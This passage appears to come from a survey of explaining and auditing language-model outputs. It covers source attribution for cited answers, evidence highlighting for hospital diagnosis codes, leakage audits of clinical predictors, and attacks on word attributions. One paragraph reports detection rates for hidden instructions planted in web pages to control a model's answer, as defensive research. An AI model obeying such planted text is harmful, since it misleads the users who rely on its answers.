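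ContextCite was tested on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The tests measured how far the answer's log-probability falls when the top-scoring sentences are removed, and how well the weights predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. The first measure is comprehensiveness on a different scale. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so it isn't a general substitute.

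ContextCite can also expose hidden instructions planted in a web page to control the model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time, but their appendix reports rates of 98.9 per cent for 91 successful attacks on Llama, 90 per cent for 20 handwritten attacks on Phi, and 85 per cent for 22 automatically generated ones.

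The 32 extra runs take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. They can run in parallel, the same runs work for every sentence of the answer, and a system could wait to do them until a user asks. But the program needs the model's exact probabilities, so the company that runs a chatbot can use it more easily than the reader can.

The linear surrogate fails when sources repeat each other. Suppose two sentences both give the height, and the logit is 3 with either or both of them and −4 with neither. The surrogate gives each a weight of about 3.5 and predicts that removing one will lower the logit by that much, but the logit stays at 3. Removing one sentence at a time does even worse, since it gives both a score of zero. ContextCite can also miss the source of a sentence that follows from an earlier one. If the model answers that a man was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the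 birth year in the answer already determines his age, so removing the source has little effect on the stated age.

Low weights are also hard to interpret. When Llama correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, no sentence in the article had a weight above 0.04. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the article may have mentioned the party so often that no single sentence mattered. A reader who wants to verify the answer needs a sentence that names the party, whether or not the model used it.

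### How citations affect trust

Citations influence readers even when they don't explain anything. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some of them, the program replaced the relevant citations with random ones from other people's questions.

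Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that trust rose even with random citations, but they don't report a test of that increase across all answers. They also analysed about 3,000 ratings as if they were independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

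Participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8 per cent). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but this is a correlation, and people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check. When someone checked a random citation, average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from trust in an answer with no citation. People who discovered an irrelevant source didn't trust later answers less.

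Even the relevant citations in this experiment came from a program that sent GPT-4's finished answer to Google and cited the top results, so GPT-4 wrote its answers without the pages that increased people's trust in it. Ding and colleagues measured trust but not accuracy, so they can't say whether the increase did harm. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but the researchers had checked the linked pages first.

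### Who needs support and who needs use

Someone who wants to know the height of the lighthouse needs a source that supports the answer. If a reliable page gives the height as 41 metres, it doesn't matter to them that the model could have answered without it. Nor does it matter to a journalist who will cite the page rather than the chatbot.

Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine, it isn't enough for a cited document to support the answer; the model must also have used it, because the documents are complex and users may struggle to check the answer against them. Their concern is reasonable, since a lawyer asking about one contract doesn't want an answer based on what such contracts usually say. But a model can rely on the right clause and misread it, so the lawyer still has to read the clause, though evidence of what the model used can help the lawyer decide which clause to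 read first.

The company that runs the system has a stronger need to know whether the model used the source it cites. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers that they have 30 days to return goods and links to the returns page. Thirty days is a common period, so the model might give this answer without using the page. As long as the page also says 30, any check that it supports the answer will pass. If the shop then shortens the period to 14 days, the chatbot may go on saying 30 with the same link, and most customers won't open it. The company can test for this in advance by changing the number in a test copy of the page and seeing whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues list a similar condition for a faithful citation. An engineer tracing a wrong answer also needs to know which text the model used, because the sentence that led to the error doesn't support the answer and a search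 for supporting text would miss it.

For a long report with hundreds of links, it would help to combine the two by having a program find the few sentences that most influenced a claim and then check whether they support it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama only the sentences with the highest weights, it judged the correctness of its own answers better than it did with the full text. A person could read those sentences in seconds instead of searching a whole page, but the researchers didn't test the method with people.

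Neither check covers what an answer leaves out. *DeepTRACE* reports that search engines and research agents often gave one-sided and very confident answers to questions under debate. Even if every page cited in such an answer supported its sentence and influenced it, the reader would still have to search for the pages that argue the opposite.

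## Assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records

A hospital coder, like the reader of a cited answer, needs a passage that supports the output. Here the passage comes from one patient's record, and the output is a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's system for recording diagnoses in a standard form. If a doctor writes that a patient was admitted with "severe hypertension", the coder assigns I10, the code for essential (primary) hypertension. Coders find the conditions that doctors have documented and translate each one into a code, but they don't make diagnoses themselves.

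Researchers use diagnosis codes for statistics, and hospitals use them for billing. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025), a patient's codes and main diagnosis together determine how much the hospital receives. A code that the record doesn't support is therefore a billing error, and the coder must be able to point to the text that supports each code.

When software suggests a code such as "I10" without showing the evidence for it, a coder has to search the record to check it. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) describes this search as slow and strenuous when the record is long and has many codes. If the software highlights "severe hypertension" in the record, the coder can check the suggestion in seconds.

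A record in the main research dataset runs to about 2,000 words, the American version of the ICD has roughly 72,000 billable codes, and the evidence for a code is typically about two words long. Each code also needs its own explanation, because "severe hypertension" supports I10 (hypertension) but not a code for smoking. For a record with twelve codes, feature attribution produces about 24,000 scores, but the coder wants perhaps a dozen short phrases. Beckh and colleagues consider LIME and SHAP unsuitable for this task because they have to run the model on so many variants of each text.

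### What coders marked as evidence

Most tests of these explanations use MDACE, a dataset that Cheng and colleagues published in 2023. Professional coders recoded 302 admissions from MIMIC-III, a collection of American intensive care records, and marked the words that supported each code. They worked in two teams. One marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify the code. The other, which coded only some of the documents, marked complete evidence, meaning all the evidence in the document.

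| | Sufficient evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marked spans (9,499 in total) | 3,936 | 5,563 |
| Average number of labels per document | 11.3 | 31.4 |
| Average length of a span (tokens) | 2.18 | 1.96 |

Sufficient evidence suits the coder's job, since one good passage is enough to justify a code. It is less suitable for testing a model, because if a record mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only one mention, a model that highlights a different one gets no credit.

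Beckh and colleagues compared the evidence for 331 codes that both teams had assigned to the same document. The sufficient evidence was a strict subset of the complete evidence for only 55 of them, although one would expect the complete evidence to include it. This count may leave out codes for which both teams marked exactly the same words. Even so, the two teams of professionals evidently marked different words for many of the same codes.

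Some codes are easier to match than others. The evidence for I10 appears 133 times in the dataset but in only eight wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". The code for a history of nicotine dependence has 20 evidence spans in 19 wordings. One of them is "in the distant past", which supports the code only when read with the mention of smoking earlier in the sentence.

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) points out further problems with MDACE. MDACE's coders worked from scratch, and their codes differ considerably from the original ones that researchers use to train their models. When Li and colleagues ran PLM-ICD, a standard classifier, 78 per cent of its eight highest-ranked codes matched the original labels, but only 55 per cent matched MDACE's.

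They therefore built another dataset from 150 newer records, in which medical professionals also marked indirect evidence such as medication. It has about 2.4 marked spans per code, compared with 1.2 in MDACE, and the spans are more than twice as long. Highlighting a blood pressure drug as evidence for I10 might count as correct on the new dataset and as an error on MDACE.

### A separate set of attention weights for each code

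In 2018, Mullenbach and colleagues introduced a network that has influenced most later work on explaining codes. An ordinary attention layer has one set of weights for the whole text, whereas theirs has a set for each code. If $h_i$ is the vector for word $i$, the weight of that word for code $l$ is

$$\alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(u_l \cdot h_i)}{\sum_k \exp(u_l \cdot h_k)}$$

where $u_l$ is a vector that the network learns for the code. The network then computes the probability of the code from a summary of the record in which these weights decide how much each word counts:

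$$p_l = \sigma\Big(z_l \cdot \sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\, h_i\Big)$$

Here $z_l$ is a second learned vector for the code, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For I10, the weights might concentrate on "hypertension", and for a smoking code, on "smoked". The software can show the words with the highest weights as the explanation, although researchers dispute whether attention explains a prediction.

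Mullenbach and colleagues asked a physician to judge such explanations for 100 codes in discharge summaries. For each code, the physician read four 14-token snippets, each chosen by a different method, and rated how informative they were. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) reports that the physician found 46 of the attention network's snippets informative, compared with 41 from logistic regression and 36 from a similar network without attention.

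The highest score, 48, went to a method that looked for the words most similar to the code's official description. It uses no coding model, so its snippets can't explain any model's decision. The physician's ratings therefore measure the snippets' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to a model.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to explain a variant of this network with a surrogate. They trained 8,922 linear models, one per code, to predict the network's output from the words in a discharge summary. Unlike LIME, which fits a new surrogate for each text, this method gives a word the same weight in every record, so a developer can see which words raise I10 in general. But the surrogate doesn't account for word order, so "hypertension" adds as much to I10 in "no history of hypertension" as in "severe hypertension".

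The surrogate is quite faithful to the network, as Wood-Doughty and colleagues say, but only in its rankings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's. When they turned both sets of scores into yes-or-no decisions, the F1 between them was only 0.42, partly because the surrogate's scores are not proper probabilities. They suggest checking that the two models agree on a particular code before using the surrogate to explain it, which seems essential given the low F1.

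They had no physician to rate the surrogate's snippets, so they trained a classifier on the earlier physician's ratings. It predicted 67 per cent of held-out ratings correctly. The classifier rated 65 of the surrogate's 99 snippets as informative and 48 of the network's. After they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges were 39 to 59 for the surrogate and 34 to 52 for the network, so the surrogate's advantage is doubtful. Edin and colleagues also note that another team's 2022 linear surrogate gave no better explanations than attention.

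### Training for robustness and combining two scores

Cheng and colleagues improved the highlights by training a model's attention to match the coders' marks. This requires experts to mark evidence, and to do it again for every new version of the ICD. Edin and colleagues looked for a way to get equally good highlights without marked evidence.

Their first idea was to make the model less sensitive to irrelevant words, so that fewer of them would appear in its explanations. They tried three kinds of training:

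- Input gradient regularization adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L$, so that the model minimises $L + \lambda \lVert \nabla_X L \rVert_2$. The added term is large when small changes to the word vectors $X$ would change the loss a lot.
- Projected gradient descent searches for the small change to the word vectors that does the most damage, then trains the model to assign the right codes despite it.
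- Token masking finds a mask that hides about 90 per cent of the input and trains the model to give the same output from what is left.

Input gradient regularization and token masking made the explanations more plausible on most measures.

The second idea was a new attribution method. Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and input times gradient often highlighted irrelevant words, but rarely the same ones. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two scores:

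$$s_{l,i} = \alpha_{l,i} \cdot \left\lVert x_i \odot \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that represents word $i$ at the input, $f_l$ is the model's output for code $l$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A word gets a high product only if it scores high on both parts. The figures below are illustrative.

| Token | Attention for I10 | Input times gradient | AttInGrad |
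|---|---|---|---|
| "hypertension" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| "severe" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Full stop | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| "patient" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

Attention alone would rank the full stop first, and input times gradient alone would rank "patient" first. But both parts of the AttInGrad score are always positive or zero, so the score can't distinguish a word that raises the probability of a code from one that lowers it. In "no history of hypertension", the word "no" might get a high score for I10.

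Edin and colleagues tested the methods on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE. They compared AttInGrad on a model trained with token masking to the attention weights of a model trained on marked evidence. The two agreed with the coders about equally well, in F1 and in the share of marked evidence among the top five tokens. AttInGrad left fewer codes without any highlight. It also did better on comprehensiveness and on sufficiency, where its score was half that of the attention weights (lower is better).

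The comparison changed both the training and the attribution method, so it doesn't show that marked evidence is useless. When Beckh and colleagues used AttInGrad on both kinds of model, the one trained on marked evidence had more exact matches and fewer complete misses. They also point out that the other approach still needs some marked evidence to set the score at which the software highlights a word. A hospital that uses another language or coding system would therefore need to have a small set of records marked.

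### Matches that would help a coder

F1 counts each token as right or wrong, but a coder can use a highlight that is slightly off. If the software highlights "hypertension" but not "severe", the coder still finds the right line. Beckh and colleagues therefore sorted explanations into five categories. Suppose the coder marked "severe hypertension" near the start of a record that mentions hypertension again several hundred words later.

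| Category | Rule | Example of what the model highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same tokens as the coder | "severe hypertension" |
| Proximate | Touches every span the coder marked, with any extra tokens within ten tokens | "hypertension" in the same phrase |
| Partial | Some overlap, but misses a marked span or includes distant tokens | "hypertension" in both places |
| No match | No token in common | "hypertension" in the later passage only |
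| Empty | No token scores high enough | Nothing |

They applied these categories to two of the models that Edin and colleagues had trained, with AttInGrad as the explanation method. The better model, which was trained on marked evidence, highlighted at least one correct token for about 80 per cent of the 586 pieces of marked evidence in the test records.

Many of the apparent misses were usable too. Two of the researchers compared the words in the "no match" category and judged that 46 per cent of the better model's highlights there, and 53 per cent of the other model's, meant the same as the coder's evidence. If these count as successes, the better model highlighted suitable words in roughly nine cases out of ten. But the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and saw the words without their context, so they couldn't tell whether a second mention of "hypertension" referred to the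 patient or to a relative.

Beckh and colleagues included codes that the model failed to suggest, so these percentages don't describe what a coder would see. The better model suggested the right code in only 374 of the 586 cases. The test also leaves out wrongly suggested codes, because nobody had marked evidence for them. A convincing highlight could do the most harm when the suggested code is wrong, and the researchers recommend at least reporting how many such suggestions there are.

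Beckh and colleagues also found that when a model highlighted fewer words for a code, it was more likely to miss that code when the record should have had it. This result isn't enough to justify warning coders about suggested codes with very short evidence, because coders never see the codes a model misses or the evidence for them. For example, a model that gives I10 a very low probability may also find few words with high scores for it. A warning would be useful, but to support it, researchers would need to show that short evidence is also more common among wrong suggestions than among right ones.

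The individual examples suggest some simple improvements. The models split words into pieces, so a highlight may cover only "pirin" in "aspirin". The software should highlight the whole word. Neither model found the evidence in "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", which the software had split into nine pieces because it was in capitals. In one record a model highlighted "hypertension" in four places, but a coder might prefer to see it highlighted only once.

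### Writing the evidence before the code

A generative model can copy out the evidence as part of its answer. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write a short piece of evidence, then the code, then the code's official description, and to repeat this through the record. For our example it would write "severe hypertension", I10, and "Essential (primary) hypertension".

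Zhang and colleagues' method, Span-Centric Learning, addresses the shortage of records with marked evidence. Much of what a coder knows is which phrases go with which codes, and a model can learn these pairings without reading whole records. They had a larger language model extract supporting phrases from records that already had codes. They also added terms from the official ICD index and had the larger model write new phrases for rare codes by adapting those of closely related codes. The same model rejected phrases that no clinician would write or that didn't support the code, and wrote replacements.

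The smaller model first learned to give the code for each phrase. It then trained on 248 complete records with evidence, mixed with more of the phrases so that it wouldn't forget them. Without the added phrases, its F1 on MDACE fell from 57.2 to 43.8.

| Method | F1 on MDACE (%) | F1 on outpatient notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Span-Centric Learning | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| PLM-ICD, an older classifier | 54.8 | 21.0 |
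| Best of two multi-step systems that use GPT-5, for each dataset | 46.0 | 62.0 |

Nearly all of the written evidence (98.9 per cent) appeared word for word in the record, so a coder can find it with an ordinary text search. In 74.5 per cent of cases, the written evidence overlapped with the evidence that coders had marked.

Coders don't fully agree with each other, so an F1 of 57.2 is less poor than it looks. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes. Of all the codes that either team assigned to a note, both teams assigned 73 per cent. The figure rose only to 77 per cent after clinical coders removed indefensible codes. An overlap of 73 per cent corresponds to an F1 of about 84. Span-Centric Learning scored 67.3 on notes from the same collection, so it still agrees with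 coders less than they agree with each other.

Part of the disagreement comes from different conventions. Some coders record every condition in a note, while others record only those the doctor dealt with that day. A quotation of about two words can't explain that choice. The phrase "severe hypertension" shows that the doctor documented the condition, but a coder who disagrees with the suggested code may be asking whether this hospital would code it for this visit. To answer that, the explanation would have to state the coding rule as well as quote the record.

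### Whether the evidence determines the code

The model may not derive the code from the evidence, even though the evidence comes first in the answer, because the whole record is still in the prompt when the model writes the code. It might predict I10 from a list of drugs and write "severe hypertension" as its evidence because such phrases usually come before I10 in its training data. This would be the post-rationalisation that Wallat and colleagues describe for citations.

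There is some reason to think the evidence does matter. The model learned from about 200,000 short phrases to predict a code from a phrase alone. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on complete records, adding the evidence to the answers raised its F1 from 36.8 to 43.9. However, the gain may have come from learning which parts of a record to use, so it doesn't prove that a particular code depends on the evidence the model writes just before it.

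One could test this directly by leaving the record unchanged, replacing the model's "severe hypertension" with "type 2 diabetes", and letting it continue. If it then writes a diabetes code, the written evidence strongly influences the code, but if it still writes I10, the code came from something other than that evidence. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments measure how accurate the codes are and how well the evidence matches the coders' marks, not whether the evidence influences the codes.

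Developers can also build a system so that its final decision has to depend on the evidence. *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Chinese hospital records. It lists candidate codes for each diagnosis and splits each code's meaning into cause, site in the body, pathology and symptoms. It then searches the record for sentences that support each part. A language model reads only the candidate code, those sentences and some notes on where they came from, then judges whether the evidence supports the code.

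In one example, one sentence in the record locates an abscess in a particular gland, and another reports that a laboratory test found gonorrhoea bacteria. The correct code specifies both the site and the cause, so neither sentence is enough alone. The final model reads only these sentences, though we still don't know how it weighs them. This design needs longer evidence than the two-word spans in MDACE, because the word "hypertension" alone doesn't show whether the sentence is about the patient or the patient's mother.

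### When a highlight matches for the wrong reason

A highlight that agrees with the coder's evidence may not show what the model relied on. Beckh and colleagues found that the models sometimes highlighted a drug along with the condition, such as "ACE" (from ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug) with "hypertension". They doubt that a drug should count as evidence, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. ACE inhibitors, for example, also treat heart failure.

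Suppose a classifier has learned to suggest I10, the code for hypertension, mainly when a record mentions ACE inhibitors. If its developers then train its attention to match the coders' marks, it may highlight only the word "hypertension" while still relying on mentions of the drug. Pruthi and colleagues' biography classifiers kept using gender words in this way. Li and colleagues trained attention on evidence that a language model had marked, which carries the same risk.

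Edin and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. The model trained on marked evidence had the worse sufficiency score, although both models' highlights agreed with coders about equally well, so it probably relied more on words it didn't highlight. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two models may also differ in how they react to missing text.

As with cited answers, this hardly matters to the person checking a single suggestion. It matters more to the hospital, because the same classifier would tend to miss patients whose hypertension isn't being treated with that drug. When it misses a patient, it doesn't suggest the hypertension code, so the coder sees no highlight that looks wrong.

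Developers can check whether the model needs an explicit mention of hypertension to suggest the code I10. They delete "severe hypertension" and every other mention of the condition from a test record, leave the drugs in, and run the model again. If it still suggests I10, something other than those mentions is enough to produce the code.

### Coders working with the evidence

Among these researchers, only You and colleagues measured whether evidence helps coders do their job. They chose 100 records from 22 hospital departments, and two coders with more than five years of experience decided on the correct codes. Two novices, with less than two years of experience, and two intermediate coders, with two to five years, then coded the records under three conditions: with MKE-Coder's suggestions and evidence, with suggestions from an older program called MSMN and no evidence, and with no help. The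 coders waited at least three weeks between conditions so that they would forget the records.

| Gain with MKE-Coder | Novices | Intermediate coders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with MSMN | 6.66% | 3.30% |
| Accuracy, compared with no help | 8.65% | 3.35% |
| Speed, compared with MSMN | 26.02% | 33.00% |
| Speed, compared with no help | 34.15% | 37.38% |

MSMN's suggestions seem to have made almost no difference to the intermediate coders' accuracy, since MKE-Coder improved it by nearly the same amount over MSMN as over no help. MKE-Coder shows coders evidence, but it also suggests better codes. In a separate test in which both programs received the same evidence, it was right 74.3 per cent of the time and MSMN 68.5 per cent. No coders in the study saw MKE-Coder's suggestions without the evidence, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the evidence and how much from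 the better codes.

The gains in speed are large enough to matter to a hospital, but each group had only two coders, and You and colleagues report no statistical test. All the coders also worked through the same 100 records three times. If they followed the paper's order of conditions, starting with MKE-Coder, practice would have made them faster in the other two, and the real gains may be larger than those in the table.

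The intermediate coders also judged that almost half of the evidence fully supported the code, nearly half partly supported it, and 3.84 per cent didn't support it. You et al. suggest that a coder can skip the rest of the record when the evidence fully supports the code. This would save the most time, but the coder couldn't then notice a condition for which the program suggested no code.

The study doesn't report how often coders accepted a wrong code, so the overall gain in accuracy could hide some over-reliance. The coders said that seeing the evidence made them trust the program more and tolerate its mistakes better, because they could understand how it had gone wrong. That may help a hospital introduce the software, but coders still have to reject the wrong codes. A follow-up could show every coder the same suggestions, with the evidence for half of the records and without it for the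 rest, and count how many wrong codes they accept in each half.

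## Auditing models that predict outcomes from clinical notes

Hospital coders look for something a doctor has already written down. Some hospital software instead predicts what will happen to a patient, such as whether they will go home tomorrow or die in intensive care, and no passage in the record can prove such a prediction right. The people who most need an explanation are the developer and the hospital's auditor, who have to decide whether staff should use the model. Like someone checking whether a classifier of biographies uses gender as a shortcut, they want to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as text in the notes that gives away the outcome, or a patient's race or gender when these are irrelevant to the prediction.

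### Notes that give away the outcome

Leakage means that a model's training and test data contain information about the outcome that the model won't have when people use it. Suppose a hospital wants to predict on the day of an operation which patients will go home the next day, so that it can plan its beds. It trains a model on old notes, one of which reads "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The surgeon has already predicted the discharge, so the model will do well on old notes with such plans just by detecting them. But it may be little use for a patient whose surgeon hasn't written a plan yet, and if there is a plan, staff can read it themselves.

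Leaving out every note written after the moment of prediction is an obvious precaution, but it wouldn't exclude the surgeon's sentence, which was written the day before the discharge.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used word scores to find such text. Their data covered 1,956 planned spine operations at one academic hospital, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for clinical text, to predict next-day discharge from the notes, then computed SHAP scores for the words in the training notes. "Discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were consistently among the words that contributed most to predictions of discharge.

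The researchers then masked any word in the training notes that had one of the highest average scores and was also on their predefined list of discharge-related words. They retrained the model on the masked notes and tested both the original and retrained models on unmasked notes.

| | Original model | Retrained on masked notes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (chance of ranking a next-day discharge above a longer stay) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
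| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Brier score (low is good) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

At these rates, among 1,000 similar patients, the original model would correctly predict 152 of the 224 next-day discharges and wrongly predict discharge for 97 other patients. The retrained model would correctly predict 128 of the discharges and wrongly predict 66.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a next-day discharge and 0 otherwise:

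$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence, since a wrong prediction made with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum of squared errors and one made with 0.6 adds 0.36. Always predicting the average rate of 22 per cent would score about 0.174. The retrained model ranked patients slightly worse but had a better Brier score, so its probabilities were probably better calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the patients given a 30 per cent chance of discharge go home.

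### Why a lower score can mean a better model

As an illustration, suppose the test data contain 100 next-day discharges, and 40 of the notes already mention the discharge plan. One model catches all 40 of those and half of the other 60, for a total of 70. A second model never learned to look for plans, so it had to learn from pain control and walking, and it catches 60 per cent of both groups. The first model does better on the test, but if the hospital runs the models before any surgeon has written a plan, the first will catch only 50 of every 100 discharges, while the second will still catch 60. The test favoured the first model because some of the test notes, like the training notes, already contained the plan.

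Cho and colleagues attribute their lower scores to the removal of leakage, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Masking useful words would also lower a model's scores, and masking words at random might make it less overconfident. They acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't try random masking. A more direct test would hide the discharge plans in the test notes as well. If the original model scored higher because of leakage, its lead should then disappear.

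The audit could also find only the leaks that someone had thought of, because a word had to be on the list to count as one. SHAP confirmed that the model used those words, but a developer could have masked the whole list without SHAP. To find an unexpected leak, such as a note that a relative is bringing the car, someone would have to read the high-scoring words that aren't on the list. Masking single words also may not hide a plan. In the paper's example, the audit masks "tomorrow" but leaves "Likely home".

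Another possible leak is in how the researchers selected the notes. For patients who went home the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they excluded notes written on or after the day before discharge, which could leave in notes from the second or third day after surgery. Elsewhere, they describe all the notes as written on the day of surgery. If any later notes were included, the words "second day after surgery" would reveal that the patient hadn't gone home the next day.

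The hospital may not need the notes for this prediction. A model built from structured data, such as procedure codes and demographic details, reached an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042, better than either language model. An auditor would still want to know when staff entered those codes and which demographic details the model used.

### Turning long notes into questions or keywords

Reading word scores for thousands of long notes is slow. Developers can instead restrict the text the model receives.

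*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) turns each note into answers to 50 fixed questions. To choose the questions, the researchers showed a large language model 1,000 intensive care admission notes, half from patients who died, and asked it for 20 questions per note that might help to predict death, each with an importance score. They merged duplicates among the 20,000 suggestions and kept the 50 questions with the highest total importance. The large model then answered these questions for every patient, writing "N/A" if the note didn't contain the answer, and a smaller language model learned to predict death from the answers alone.

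An auditor can read 50 questions in a few minutes and strike out any that the model shouldn't use. K and colleagues used two models, and none of the questions from one of them asks about race or gender. But the answers are free text, so an answer about the main diagnosis could still begin with "72-year-old Black woman". Another question asks for the current treatment plan, and an answer such as "comfort measures only" would reveal the outcome. The large model might also invent an answer. Even if auditors know what information the smaller model received, they can't tell from that how it used each answer. K and colleagues suggest computing a separate score for each answer and adding up the scores, which would show how much each answer contributed.

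*TT-XAI* (Miok, Škrlj and colleagues, 2025) reduces clinical notes to keywords. Its program links words that follow each other in the note and ranks each word by how often it lies on the shortest path between other words. It keeps up to 512 words and short phrases per note. A classifier then uses these to predict whether a patient with kidney stones stayed in hospital longer than the median.

| | ClinStructor | TT-XAI |
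|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Death in intensive care | Long hospital stay |
| Records | 10,166 | 467 |
| Score with the original notes | AUROC 0.889 (Llama models), 0.882 (Qwen models) | F1 0.665 at 512 tokens, 0.690 at 1,024 |
| Score with the shortened notes | AUROC 0.860 (Llama), 0.869 (Qwen) | F1 0.767 at 512 tokens, 0.743 at 1,024 |
| Test with readers | None | Three specialists rated ten pairs of explanations |

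K and colleagues attribute their loss of one to three points to information that the 50 answers leave out. They also write that 10 questions do almost as well as 50. This was true for Llama (0.849 with 10 questions and 0.854 with 50), but Qwen scored only 0.741 with 10 questions and 0.849 with 20.

Some of the missing information may have been leakage, in which case part of the loss is an improvement. K and colleagues cite leakage, such as the phrase "the patient has passed away", as a reason for their method, but they didn't measure how much of it the questions removed. They also didn't test whether the model was less biased or worked better at another hospital, the other benefits they hope for.

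The gain in *TT-XAI* is suspect for the opposite reason. The notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they already know about its complications and delays. Miok and colleagues want to identify early which patients are at risk of a long stay, but no discharge summary exists at that point. The summaries often ran to more than 6,000 tokens, so a classifier limited to 512 often received less than a tenth of the text, while the keywords came from the whole summary. The keywords may have helped partly by adding events from late in the stay, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss.

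The test with readers is weak too. Miok and colleagues asked a language model to give reasons for long stays, either from the summary alone or with the keywords added. A second model shortened the reasons to at most three points. The specialists rated the versions with keywords 3.15 out of 5 on average for clarity and clinical usefulness, and the others 2.58. Most of the difference came from one specialist, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00, and another slightly preferred the versions without keywords. The reasons also came from a different model from the classifier, so an auditor can't use them to learn what the classifier relied on. Miok and colleagues also limited LIME to the keywords and medical terms. Deleting the words this version ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting those ranked highest by ordinary LIME. This is better evidence for an auditor, though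 it comes from only 20 patients.

### Word scores that change with one word

An auditor who relies on word scores needs them to be stable. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard had earlier written a program that swaps words to change an explanation but not the predicted label, and in *DARE* (2023) they adapted it to medical text. A general list of synonyms covers little medical vocabulary, so they used language models to suggest replacements that fit the context. For the hospital records, they used a model trained on clinical notes.

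In one patient's review of an antidepressant, the program replaced "happier" with "anything" in the phrase "I didn't feel much better or happier". The classifier predicted the same rating with the same confidence, but many words that had counted for the rating now counted against it. The similarity between the words' old and new scores was −0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse pattern.

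Hospital discharge summaries were among the worst affected. Their average similarity after the attack was 0.00 for integrated gradients (a widely used gradient-based method), 0.08 and 0.35 for two other attribution methods, and 0.70 for attention, though stability alone doesn't make attention faithful.

Ivankay and colleagues also trained classifiers to keep their word scores steady under such changes. This raised the similarity for integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.65 on cancer research abstracts and from 0.48 to 0.86 on drug reviews. They don't report results for this training on the discharge summaries, where a simpler kind of robust training left the similarity for integrated gradients at 0.00.

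These are worst cases, like those in the earlier attack, but they are another reason not to judge a model by the highlights on one record. Cho and colleagues averaged their scores over the training notes, which should reduce the problem. They also used SHAP, which the attack didn't cover.

### Changing a patient's gender inside the model

Demographic bias is harder to find from the words in a note, because a note can suggest a patient's race without stating it, for example by mentioning an interpreter. Some researchers therefore look for race and gender in the model's activations.

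*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Researchers have also applied this method to search rankers. If the output changes as expected, the copied activations carry the information being studied and the model can act on it.

The researchers studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94 per cent were women, compared with about 76 per cent of real patients in the United States. To change this, they ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the activations for "Male" in one part of a middle layer. They then ran the request for a patient with multiple sclerosis, replaced the activations in the same part of the model at the end of the disease's name with the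 saved ones, and let the model finish its answer.

To find the right place, they repeated this for each layer and word and computed a rewrite score. If $p$ is the probability of the word "Male" before patching and $p_*$ the probability after it, the score is

$$\frac{p_* - p}{1 - p}$$

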